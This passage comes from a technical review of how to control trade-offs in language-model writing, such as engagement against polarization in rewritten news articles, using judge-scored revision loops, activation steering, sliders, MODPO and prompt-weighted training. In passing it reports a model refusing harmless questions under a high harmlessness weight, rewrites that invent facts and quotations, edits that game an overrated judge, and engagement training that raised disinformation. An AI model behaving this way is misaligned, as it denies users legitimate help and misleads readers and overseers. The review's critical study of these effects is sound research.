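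The loop would need a reliable score for each objective to work for an editor. Scoring engagement and neutrality would probably require a judge model, and in the newspaper study by Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, the judge's ratings accounted for only about 42% of the variation in human ratings of engagement. Keeping the highest-rated edits will tend to favor those that the judge overrates. After many rounds, the judge's score could rise while readers saw no improvement.

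The check on what must stay unchanged can have the same problem. In the reading study, an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would have passed the content check, because the number would still be there. A newspaper would need a separate check for factual errors. The paper also recommends testing the final texts against a measure that the loop did not optimize, such as human ratings.

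The target must be feasible too, or the loop will use up all its rounds and fail. The reading study found a subtler problem near the ends of the scale. At the three middle levels, the final passages averaged within about a quarter of a grade of the target's centre, but at the hardest level they remained 1.6 to 2.1 grades above it.

Best-of-N sampling also relies on a score, but it picks among complete drafts instead of correcting one. It suits a model that sometimes produces a good draft by chance, while a revision loop can improve a draft that only partly succeeds.

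### Steering through internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers representing the text so far. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes. The simplest method, difference-in-means, computes a steering vector v by averaging the activations for texts that show a quality and subtracting the average for texts that don't. As the model writes, the program replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering.

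This looks promising for trade-offs because the user can raise or lower α. But the scale of α is arbitrary, so setting it to 0.7 for engagement and 0.3 for neutrality wouldn't make the model weigh the two objectives 70/30.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. Each method had to make Gemma 2 models, released in 2024, include a given concept in their answers. A judge model gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which gives the lowest ratings the most weight. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

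| Method | 2-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Best fine-tuning method (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added parameters (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Best activation steering method (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Its low score surprised some researchers because it had seemed a promising way to understand and control models. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed that part of the problem was the choice of features. With better-chosen features and a separately tuned strength for each, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, but prompting still did better. They describe steering with these features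 as "controlled damage", and point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

Prompting outperformed fine-tuning in *AxBench*, but this is weak evidence about an organisation with thousands of its own articles. Each fine-tuned model learned from only about 72 examples of its concept, and the test didn't ask for a specific amount of any quality. Prompting also outperformed activation steering, and that result is more informative because steering more strongly towards one quality consistently made the models worse at following the user's instruction.

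*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* shows that prompting has the greatest advantage over steering when the goal is to use a specific word or phrase. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored about 3 out of 4 on this goal, while a steering vector trained on preference pairs scored 1.9 and difference-in-means scored 0.1. For a broad quality, such as enthusiasm, the two best steering methods matched prompting's score of about 3. Steering did best on some personality traits. The trained vector scored 3.5 for making the model express a trait in a particular manner, compared with 3.2 for a prompt without examples.

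How well steering works also depends on the kind of goal. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, with Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Steering seems better at strengthening a tendency the model already has than at supplying knowledge. It may therefore work well for making prose livelier but less well for political neutrality, which depends on the facts and arguments in each article.

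*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method to copy the changes that a successful prompt makes to a model's activations. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering briefly, sometimes for only one token, often keeps much of the effect and does less harm to the model's other abilities. The paper still describes prompting as a strong baseline. Activation steering requires access to the model's internal workings, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

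### Sliders instead of words

A slider can give a user finer control over a prompt without training or steering vectors. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* turns phrases in a prompt, such as "funny", into sliders. For each possible next token, the program compares the model's probability with and without the phrase, then scales the difference:

log p(token) = log p(token without phrase) + λ × [log p(token with phrase) − log p(token without phrase)]

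At λ = 0, the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1, the model writes as it would with the ordinary prompt. If "funny" makes a word three times as likely, setting λ to 2 makes it nine times as likely, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With several sliders, the program adds their effects together.

The formula resembles the tilted distribution that fine-tuning aims for, but each λ multiplies the model's association between a phrase and the next word rather than one of the newspaper's scores.

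The team compared this method with written settings such as "formality: 2/7" on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. Ideally, raising a setting by one point on the 7-point scale would raise a judge model's rating by one point. The rating rose by an average of only 0.32 points with written settings and 0.61 with the new method. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest, a change of 6 points, would raise the rating by about 1.9 points with written settings and 3.7 with the new method. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters. The team also tested a wider range of λ than the finished slider allows, so the slider's own slope could be different.

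In one study, 12 participants tried to match target texts with four required qualities. They achieved an average of 3.61 of the qualities with the sliders and other controls, compared with 3.31 in an ordinary chat. The difference is statistically significant but small, and all the participants were experienced users of language models. Most preferred the controls for adjusting style, but eight often preferred plain prompting for simple tasks. One participant used the display of each control's effects to discover that the part of a prompt about emphasizing a paper's contributions conflicted with the part about keeping the text accurate.

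Sliders also require more computation, because the model must process each token once for every active slider or on/off switch, plus two more times. The method needs access to token probabilities, so the team ran it on an open model. *DimSteer* (2026) finds possible style controls automatically from how a model's responses to one prompt vary. It treats these controls as approximate and specific to that prompt, so an editor couldn't assume that a setting chosen for one article would have the same effect on the next.

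## A direct comparison: news articles rewritten by prompt and by fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues used both prompting and fine-tuning to make articles from *The New York Times* more engaging without making them more polarizing. Changing the percentages assigned to the two goals in a prompt had no detectable effect on the rewrites. Fine-tuning a separate model for each set of weights changed them in the expected direction. This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning gives more control over a trade-off than prompting does, but the team tried only one simple prompt, and language models did most of the scoring. The model trained with equal weights made articles more polarizing than the originals, though less so than a model trained only for engagement, and about 3% of its rewrites contained false or unverifiable claims.

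### The link between engagement and polarization

GPT-4o-mini rated 13,508 widely shared articles from January 2019 to May 2021. They averaged 7.68 for engagement and 5.53 for polarization. The newspaper's articles range from neutral to left-leaning, so the team treats the polarization score as a measure of leftward slant.

Articles that scored one point higher for engagement scored 1.09 points higher for polarization on average. Subject matter explains little of this difference, which was still 1.07 points after controlling for topic. But engagement accounts for only about 14% of the variation in polarization, so an article can easily be engaging without being polarizing.

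A rater hired by the team scored 983 of the articles and also gave the more engaging ones higher polarization scores, by 0.73 points for each point of engagement. The rating instructions may explain part of that link, because they associated engagement with strong emotion and polarization with charged language.

The team then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every article twice, once to make it more engaging and once to make it less engaging, using prompts that didn't mention politics.

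| Version | Engagement | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.68 | 5.53 |
| More engaging | 8.99 | 5.89 |
| Less engaging | 3.10 | 3.09 |

Asking only for engagement therefore also raised polarization, though by a modest 0.36 points. When the team compared articles, each extra point of engagement came with about 0.56 extra points of polarization. That figure probably overstates how much polarization rises when a given article is made livelier. Almost all the livelier rewrites scored 9 for engagement, so the articles that gained the most engagement were those that had started lowest. Those articles also tended to start out less polarizing, which left more room for their polarization to rise. Dividing the average rise in polarization by the average rise in engagement gives only 0.27.

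The scoring method may also have affected these results. GPT-4o-mini rated each original on its own but rated the two rewrites side by side, and it had written both rewrites.

One rewrite had a misleading headline, which is a more serious problem than slant. In May 2020, the newspaper reported that health officials in Washington State had retracted a claim that people were trying to catch the coronavirus at "Covid-19 parties". According to the original headline, the parties probably hadn't involved intentional spread. The livelier version was headlined "The Shocking Rise of 'Covid-19 Parties'" and didn't mention the retraction until later. An editor who checked only the polarization score could miss a change like this.

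### Changing the percentages in the prompt

To test whether a prompt could set the balance, the team asked ChatGPT to make articles "more engaging and less polarizing", with the emphasis split 30/70, 50/50 or 70/30. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, rated each rewrite alongside the original, and no two settings differed significantly in engagement or polarization.

This doesn't prove that the percentages had no effect. Suppose the team tested 983 articles at each setting, as in their main evaluation, and the polarization scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7. The standard error of the difference between two averages would be 1.7 × √(2/983), or about 0.077. The result would be statistically significant about 80% of the time if the true difference were 0.21 points, but only about a quarter of the time if it were 0.1. Any effect was therefore probably small.

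The team also used a statistical test meant for unrelated groups of texts, even though the three versions came from the same articles. Comparing the versions article by article would probably have detected smaller differences.

The prompt didn't define the two scales, give examples of the desired balance, or let the model revise its work after seeing a score. Examples made a large difference in the *GenCtrl* formality experiment. Percentages alone did little in the newspaper study, but a better prompt might have worked.

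It is also unclear whether the unchanged scores were a failure, since a rewrite that does well on both objectives can be the best answer at several weights. The team could have checked this by comparing the weighted sums for the prompted and trained rewrites at each setting. Their significance tests compared each method only with itself, so they measure how much the output changes with the weights, not which method produces the better article.

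### How MODPO learns a trade-off

Zhou and colleagues introduced MODPO in 2024, and researchers have mainly used it to make chatbots both helpful and harmless. Cheng and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released the same year. The training has three phases:

1. **Learning to write livelier articles.** The team fine-tunes Llama on original articles paired with their more engaging versions. The result is the reference model, π_ref.
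2. **Learning to recognize polarization.** Using ordinary DPO, the team trains a copy of the reference model to prefer the less polarizing of two rewrites. This copy, π_P, provides a reward for any text y based on an article x: r_P(x,y) = β × log(π_P(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The reward is positive if the copy gives the text a higher probability than the reference model does.
3. **Learning the trade-off.** The team trains the final model, π, on pairs in which the preferred rewrite is the more engaging one. The training adjusts for the polarization reward and the chosen weights.

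To save computing power, the team used LoRA, which leaves each original table of parameters unchanged and adds to it the product of two much narrower tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million parameters. The two narrow tables, with a typical width of 8, have 65,536 parameters in total, about 0.4% as many.

In the third phase, the algorithm adjusts the model to minimize a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the pairs. For one pair, the loss is:

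loss = −log σ((D − w_P × M) / w_E)

D = β × [log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))]

M = r_P(x,y₁) − r_P(x,y₂)

- x is the original article, y₁ is the more engaging rewrite and y₂ is the less engaging one.
- w_E and w_P are the weights on engagement and on reducing polarization, and they sum to 1.
- D measures how far training has shifted the model towards y₁ and away from y₂, compared with the reference model.
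- M is the difference between the two rewrites' polarization rewards. It is negative when the livelier rewrite is the more polarizing one.
- β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the reference model.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability.

If w_E is 1 and w_P is 0, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss for engagement.

The loss is designed so that, at the ideal solution, D equals w_E times the first rewrite's lead in engagement reward plus w_P times M. For example, suppose the livelier rewrite leads by 2 on engagement reward and trails by 1 on polarization reward, so that M is −1. With β at 1, training would have these effects:

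| Weight on engagement | D | Change in the odds of y₁ over y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | × 7.4 |
| 70% | 1.1 | × 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | × 1.6 |
| 30% | −0.1 | × 0.9 |

Training for engagement alone would strongly favour the livelier version. At 50/50 the model would still favour it, but less strongly, and at 30/70 it would shift slightly towards the duller one. The formula for the tilted distribution gives the same changes.

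The weights apply to rewards that the models learn from comparisons, not to the 10-point scores. A preference pair records only which rewrite won, so a narrow win is recorded the same way as an overwhelming one. A 70% weight therefore has no fixed meaning on the scale an editor sees. The study can show whether the output shifts when the weights change, but not whether it reaches the balance a particular editor meant by 70/30.

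### Results with equal weights

The team left out articles whose two rewrites had the same polarization score. Of the remaining 11,814, they used 80% for training, 10% for choosing how long to train and 10% for testing. The test set then fell from 1,181 articles to 983 because 17% produced no usable rewrite. Failures at that rate would inconvenience a newspaper, although the team calls the fraction small.

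The main test gave engagement and polarization equal weight and compared the MODPO model with one the team had trained by DPO for engagement alone. The raters were Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hired person and a group of undergraduates. The table shows the average change from the original articles.

| Rater | Engagement, MODPO | Engagement, engagement-only | Polarization, MODPO | Polarization, engagement-only |
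|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +2.13 | +2.57 | +0.80 | +1.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.82 | +1.49 | +0.88 | +1.15 |
| Hired rater | +1.31 | +1.39 | +1.42 | +1.89 |
| Students | +0.62 | +0.62 | −0.20 | +0.23 |

By Gemini's ratings, MODPO kept 83% of the engagement-only model's gain in engagement with only 46% of its rise in polarization. All the raters rated MODPO's articles as less polarizing than the engagement-only model's. Claude and the hired rater found a smaller difference, with MODPO's rise in polarization at about three-quarters of the other model's. By the hired rater's ratings, MODPO increased polarization slightly more than engagement.

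The student ratings are the only ones in which MODPO articles were less polarizing than the originals, but they are weak evidence. The students gave 180 valid sets of ratings covering 70 articles. The paper marks the mean change of −0.20 as highly significant, but its reported standard deviation of 2.73 implies a standard error of about 0.20, so the result is easily compatible with no change. The difference of 0.43 points between the two trained models is more convincing, at about twice its standard error.

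Gemini's scores also depended on what else was in the prompt, because it rated all three versions of an article together. The originals averaged 5.37 for engagement when both rewrites came from models that started from livelier articles, and 6.81 in another test where both came from models that started from less polarizing articles. The articles in the two tests overlapped heavily, so the difference probably came mostly from the rewrites shown alongside the originals. These scores are better for ranking versions than for measuring how engaging an article is.

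The exact rise in polarization is uncertain too. The average raw scores in the paper's appendix imply an increase of 0.46 with MODPO, not 0.80. The appendix covers 998 articles instead of 983, but 15 extra articles could not account for the gap. On either figure, MODPO raises polarization much less than engagement-only training does.

The team repeated the test starting from Alpaca, an older open model. MODPO raised engagement by 1.91 points and polarization by 1.29, compared with 2.34 and 2.14 for engagement-only training. MODPO's advantage was similar to its advantage with Llama, but polarization rose more.

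This result is disappointing for an editor who wants to keep an article's original stance, which was the team's stated aim. MODPO rewards a rewrite for being less polarizing than the alternative, but it doesn't set a target level of polarization. A closed loop that rejected any rewrite more polarizing than the original would serve that aim better, provided its polarization score was reliable.

### Nine models for nine weights

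To test whether the weights mattered, the team trained nine MODPO models, varying the weight on reducing polarization from 0.1 to 0.9. Gemini scored 8,927 of their rewrites. The team then estimated how each score changed with the weight, controlling for the original article's score.

| Change in the weight on reducing polarization | Polarization | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 (the regression slope) | −0.76 | −1.42 |
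| From 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.61 | −1.14 |
| From 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.30 | −0.57 |

Both scores fell as the weight on reducing polarization rose, as expected in a trade-off. In separate comparisons of the models at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, every difference was highly significant.

The prompt test used the same range of weights, so its result can be compared with these figures. If the prompt's effects had been half as large as MODPO's, then on the earlier assumptions the test would almost certainly have detected the effect on engagement, but would have missed the effect on polarization about half the time. So there is good evidence that the percentages in the prompt changed engagement much less than training did, but weaker evidence that the same is true of polarization.

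The team prompted ChatGPT but fine-tuned Llama, so the comparison changed both the model and the method. Prompting an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with the same percentages would have been a cleaner test.

Even with training, the weight had little influence on any one article. It accounted for about 4% of the variation in the rewrites' engagement scores and, by a rough calculation, about 1% of the variation in polarization. An editor who switched from the 0.3 model to the 0.7 model would see the average scores change over many articles, but often would not see a change in the next article.

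Engagement also fell nearly twice as much as polarization, possibly because of the training data. Both objectives used the same two rewrites of each article, one livelier and one duller. The livelier rewrite was usually more polarizing, so it did better on the engagement objective but worse on the polarization one. Such pairs contain little information about how to make an article both lively and neutral.

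Changing the weight may mostly have made articles livelier or duller, with polarization changing as a result. Polarization differed by 0.48 points for each point of engagement between the livelier and duller rewrites that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and by 0.53 points across the nine trained models. The similarity fits this explanation, but the comparison is rough because different models did the scoring.

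MODPO's results were more encouraging in the equal-weight test, where it reduced polarization by 0.95 points and engagement by only 0.44 points compared with engagement-only training. Including polarization in the training at all may have helped more than adjusting its weight afterwards.

The choice of reference model had a larger effect than the weights. The team repeated the equal-weight test with a reference model trained on less polarizing rewrites instead of livelier ones. MODPO then reduced polarization by 0.78 points and left engagement almost unchanged, at −0.05. Switching reference models moved polarization by about 1.6 points and engagement by about 2.2, far more than going from the lowest weight to the highest. One reason is that the formula for the tilted distribution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the effect of the weights.

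The second version is probably closer to what a cautious editor wants, because it made articles less polarizing with almost no loss of engagement. Training only to reduce polarization lowered it by 3.29 points but also lowered engagement by 3.24.

Because each set of weights needs its own model, the number of models grows quickly as objectives are added. If weights are set in steps of 10 percentage points and every objective gets some weight, there are nine possible sets for two objectives, 36 for three and 84 for four. A publisher that needs one fixed balance could train a single model, but one that changes its priorities often would do better with a weight-conditioned model.

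### What the trained model changed in the text

The team had Gemini rate the articles on 12 features that earlier research had linked to engagement or polarization. In the original articles, these features explained about 61% of the variation in polarization scores but only 16% of the variation in engagement scores.

Strong openings and storytelling were associated with higher engagement. Provocative language correlated strongly with polarization (0.68) but only weakly with engagement (0.24). A balanced perspective correlated negatively with polarization (−0.58) and had a weak negative correlation with engagement (−0.11). An editor could therefore expect that toning down provocative language and adding other points of view would make an article less polarizing while losing little engagement.

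The MODPO model did both more than the engagement-only model. It also relied less on strong openings and storytelling. These are averages of ratings by one judge model, Gemini, which had also scored engagement and polarization. If Gemini treats provocative wording as a sign of polarization, its ratings of the two will agree whether or not readers would find the article divisive.

One article from the pandemic, for example, reported that White House staff were getting frequent coronavirus tests while the Capitol didn't have enough for returning senators. The engagement-only version called this a "startling revelation" and directly questioned President Trump's honesty. The MODPO version used milder phrases, such as "stark divide", and focused more on the unequal access. Both versions scored 8 for engagement, up from 6 for the original. Polarization stayed at 6 in the MODPO version but rose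 to 7 in the engagement-only version.

The engagement-only version also turned a paraphrase of a historian's comments into a direct quotation. Neither score would reveal that.

### Invented facts and quotations

The team checked all 983 MODPO rewrites by hand for false or unsupported claims. About 0.75% contradicted known facts, and another 2.25% included details the team couldn't verify. One rewrite gave the wrong year for the Kent State shootings and wrongly said President Nixon had sent the troops. Another cited a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the team couldn't find. In a story about protests in Hong Kong, the model added a 10-year-old boy who got separated from his parents, along with a quotation from his father.

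Cheng and colleagues conclude that hallucination was not a significant problem. Most newspapers would probably disagree, because 3% is about one article in 33. The ratings prompts also describe the texts as lead paragraphs, so full articles would have more room for errors.

Some fabrications may also be easy to overlook. One original article paraphrased a Weight Watchers employee who would have preferred to hear about losing her job in a private conversation. The rewrite turned this into a direct quotation and added the words "not a cold script over Zoom". The team flagged the rewrite for giving an unsupported number of layoffs, but the invented quotation is at least as serious.

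The check didn't cover the prompted rewrites, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made invention more or less common. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that training a model to win over an audience can make it less truthful. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes a study called "Moloch's Bargain", in which researchers fine-tuned language models to attract engagement, purchases or votes. In one comparison, the disinformation rate was 7.23% with this training and 5.7% without it.

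MODPO could include accuracy as a third objective, which Cheng and colleagues mention but didn't test. Even with that objective, a weighted sum would let the model give up some accuracy for a large enough gain in engagement. A newspaper would be better off treating accuracy as a requirement and checking every article.

### Training on articles written by people

The main experiment used synthetic training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites that Llama was trained on and labeled which were more engaging or polarizing. In effect, the fine-tuning used the results of two simple prompts, one for livelier text and one for duller text, to teach another model to produce text in between. That fits the laboratory evidence that prompts are better at controlling the direction of a change than its size. Because the data was synthetic, the experiment didn't test one of the team's main arguments for training,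 that it can make better use of a publisher's own records.

To test the method on human writing, the team used AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They gathered 9,982 events from 2012 to 2024 and kept the 5,656 with coverage from all three groups.

Each training example started with an article from the left or the right. The desired output was coverage of the same event from the opposite side, if GPT-4o-mini rated it more engaging. The preference pairs favored the opposite side's article on engagement and the centrist article on polarization.

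On 521 test articles, Gemini's ratings showed the same pattern as before. With equal weights, MODPO raised engagement by 1.85 points and polarization by 0.29. Training for engagement alone raised engagement by 2.09 points and polarization by 1.18. MODPO therefore kept almost 90% of the gain in engagement with about a quarter of the rise in polarization. This was a better result than with the synthetic data.

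The training examples taught the model to replace a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one, or the reverse. This may have helped reduce an article's original slant by pulling it towards the other side, but few newspaper editors would want articles rewritten that way. The test also used only equal weights, so it doesn't show that the model responds to changes in the weights when it learns from human writing.

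In another test with the same data, the team tried to give centrist articles a moderate leftward slant. Training only on left-leaning preferences raised the slant score by 1.29 points, while using MODPO to weight left-leaning and right-leaning preferences equally raised it by 0.16. The team says other weights could produce any slant in between, which is plausible, but they tested only one weighting. Engagement also rose, by 1.50 points with left-only training and 0.62 with MODPO, even though neither model had engagement as an objective.

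The same team ran all these replications. The Marketing Science Institute released the study as a working paper in May 2025, and the journal *Marketing Science* has invited a revised version. Nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated the percentage test with the leading models of late 2026.

### Ratings and readers

The experiment did not measure how readers behaved. The models learned to write text that GPT-4o-mini considered engaging, and the human ratings came from people who were paid to read the articles or took part in a study. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a newspaper could use records of reading, sharing and commenting to choose its weights. It could also use them to build the preference pairs, which would bring the training closer to the publisher's real goals.

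The choice of training records would matter a great deal. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller studied click and subscription records from a major European news website. Polarizing articles increased the time people spent on the site but didn't lead to more subscriptions, and they reduced subscriptions when politics was especially prominent. A model trained on reading time could therefore learn to write more polarizing articles, while one trained on subscriptions might learn to avoid them.

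## Training a model to obey weights written in its prompt

When Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite news articles, changing the percentage weights in its prompt made no detectable difference to the results. Either text is a poor way to state weights, or ordinary models have never learned what the percentages mean. Experiments with models trained to follow weights mostly support the second explanation. After this training, even a small model from 2023 changes its answers when the percentages in its prompt change. But a model can only learn weights for objectives that have scores, and some balances remain hard to reach. Most of the tests also used short chatbot answers and summaries, not news articles.

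### How the training works

One of the newest methods is MAESTRO, which Lee, Cho and Park (2026) introduced in *Which Preferences to Train On?* in October 2026. Its training repeats five steps:

1. A program draws a set of weights at random, such as 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness.
2. It puts "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in front of a user's question, with a short description of each objective.
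3. The model writes an answer.
4. A separate reward model for each objective scores the answer.
5. The program calculates the weighted sum of the scores, and reinforcement learning makes answers with high sums more likely.

Suppose the question is dangerous. A refusal scores 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, while a detailed answer scores −1 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness. If the prompt weights harmlessness at 80% and helpfulness at 20%, the refusal earns 1.4 and the detailed answer earns −0.4. At 20/80, these totals swap. Since the question is the same in both cases, the model can earn 1.4 both times only by using the percentages.

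This training also ties the percentages to the scales of particular reward models, and the model learns from experience which answers those reward models score highly.

In one example, a user asked a trained model which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals. With the weight split equally between helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

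### The same prompts without the training

Lee and colleagues also gave weighted prompts to their starting model, Llama 2 7B, after supervised fine-tuning but before any training on weights. Its answers barely changed with the percentages. This is the most relevant comparison for an editor using an off-the-shelf model.

The trained model was at an extra disadvantage in this comparison because its prompts named a pair of objectives it had not trained on. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness had to balance humour and helpfulness, and vice versa. The trained model's scores still covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to follow stated preferences.

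That conclusion may be too strong. Both pairs include helpfulness, and the reward model scores long, detailed answers as more helpful. Brief, casual replies score higher on humour, and refusals are also brief. A model that had only learned to write less when the helpfulness weight was low could therefore do fairly well on both pairs. A better test would pair two new objectives.

Llama 2 is also a poor proxy for the chat models of late 2026, which have had far more training in following instructions. In the slider experiment, written settings had about a third of the ideal effect on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, without special training. The Llama 2 result is therefore good evidence that special training can make a model follow percentages, but not that every model without it ignores them.

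Few other papers include an untrained model. *Personalized Soups* (2023) includes one, called "Preference Prompting", but its related trained method uses on-or-off preferences instead of percentages.

*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) gave some earlier evidence against stating weights in text. It compared models trained to read weights in the prompt with a method that keeps separate parameters for each objective and blends them according to the weights. The models that read weights in the prompt covered a narrower range of trade-offs, and their results could depend on how the prompt expressed the weights. Later methods got a wide range from text alone, so better training can overcome at least part of this disadvantage. Text also takes less computation, because the other method has to blend parameters again whenever the weights change.

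### From target scores to weights

The first methods put target scores, not weights, in the prompt. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes one of them, SteerLM. A model labels existing answers with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and supervised fine-tuning teaches another model to write answers that match the scores in its prompt. However, *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method did not explicitly make the model's own answers achieve the requested scores.

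*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to competing objectives. Its model reads target scores, so a program first has to convert the user's weights into scores. In the simplest version of the rule for two objectives, the program requests the maximum score for any objective with a weight of at least 50%. For an objective with a lower weight, it doubles the weight and requests a score that far up the scale. Weights of 80/20 become the maximum on the first objective and a score 40% of the way up the scale on the second. At 50/50, the program requests the maximum on both, which may be impossible.

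The method took only about 10% of the computing time of training a separate model for each set of weights with reinforcement learning. But its results seem to depend heavily on the reward models used in training. When Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with different reward models, Rewards-in-Context did much worse, while MAESTRO stayed ahead of the other methods.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), which puts the weights in the prompt. The model writes two answers to each weighted prompt, and DPO makes the one with the higher weighted sum more likely. In tests on small versions of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, changing the weights in steps of 10 percentage points gave trade-offs spread fairly evenly along the front. Gupta and colleagues still warn that weights "can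 guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) presented Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which rewards the weighted sum but also penalizes the model if its average scores are too far from the numbers in the prompt. The team trained a Llama model on 11 sets of weights and checked whether the balance of its scores followed the same order as the weights. MOC ordered all 55 pairs of settings correctly for both humour against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context got about six pairs wrong in the humour test.

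MOC also worked on weights it was not trained on. This was a fairly easy test, because the training weights were only 10 points apart and every new weight fell between two of them. The order of the results is also a lenient measure, like the rank correlations in the tests of humour and formality.

### Training on the hardest weights

These methods can succeed or fail depending on the weights used in training. Gupta and colleagues drew their weights from a Dirichlet distribution. Setting its parameter α below 1 produces mostly extreme weights, such as 95/5, and setting it above 1 produces mostly balanced ones.

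On a dataset of chatbot questions, a low α gave a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On a summarization dataset, a high α gave a model whose summaries had almost the same balance whatever the weights were. A developer therefore has to find a suitable α for each pair of objectives. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with their own model.

MAESTRO adjusts the distribution of prompt weights during training. In each round, it tries a small batch of weights, finds which ones give the model's lowest weighted sums, and makes similar weights more common in the next round. This is a minimax method, in which one part of the program looks for weights that minimize the model's weighted sum while the other trains the model to maximize it.

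The minimax rule and the average can rank models differently. Suppose 90% of the training weights are easy and 10% are hard. Model A scores 6 on the easy weights and 2 on the hard ones, and model B scores 5 and 3. Model A has the higher average, 5.6 against 4.8, but model B ranks higher under the minimax rule because its worst score is 3 rather than 2.

One weakness is that a low score doesn't always mean the model needs more training. The best possible weighted sum may be lower at some weights than at others, and the program doesn't have those best values to compare scores against.

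The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. A larger hypervolume is better. The "worst case" is the lowest weighted sum across the 11 settings. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups merge separately trained models, and Panacea feeds the weights into the network's parameters.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Worst case, harmless and helpful | Training time (GPU hours) |
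|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 8.9 | 0.76 | 9.0 |
| Bone Soups | 9.5 | 7.0 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Panacea | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 20.1 |

MAESTRO also matched or beat 11 models trained separately, one for each setting. Training those models took 102 GPU hours in total, or about 9.3 each, so MAESTRO covered the whole range with roughly the compute needed for one of them. This avoids one of the main drawbacks of MODPO, which needs a new model for each set of weights.

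A model that obeys the weights can still give bad answers if the reward model measures an objective poorly. On another dataset, models with a high harmlessness weight refused to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model for harmlessness gave these refusals high scores, so every method in the comparison had the same problem. Similarly, if a newspaper's neutrality score favoured bland writing, a high neutrality weight would produce bland articles.

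### When training pulls in two directions

Training on weighted prompts doesn't always teach a model to use the weights. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, the model's answers stayed clustered around one balance of the goals even after several rounds of training.

They suggest that the starting model's answers weren't varied enough. If one answer scores 6 on both objectives and the other scores 5 on both, the first wins at every weight, and the model learns nothing about what the weights mean. The original MO-ODPO experiments trained all the parameters of a larger model, so this failure may be due more to the small model than to the method. It also suggests that the method should work better on models that already respond to instructions about balance.

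Training examples with different weights can also conflict. An example at 80/20 may push a parameter up while one at 20/80 pushes it down, so the changes partly cancel unless the model learns to handle the two prompts differently. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that such conflicts can lead to fragmented behaviour instead of behaviour that changes smoothly with the weights. It calls this the "optimization gap".

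*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) proposes adjusting the gradients to reduce conflict between objectives. It proves that training then still respects the user's weights and approaches a point where no small change would improve every objective. But reducing the conflict doesn't help the model reach balances that a weighted sum never selects.

### Balances that a weighted sum skips

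Suppose a model can write three versions of an article:

| Draft | Engagement | Neutrality | 30/70 | 50/50 | 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

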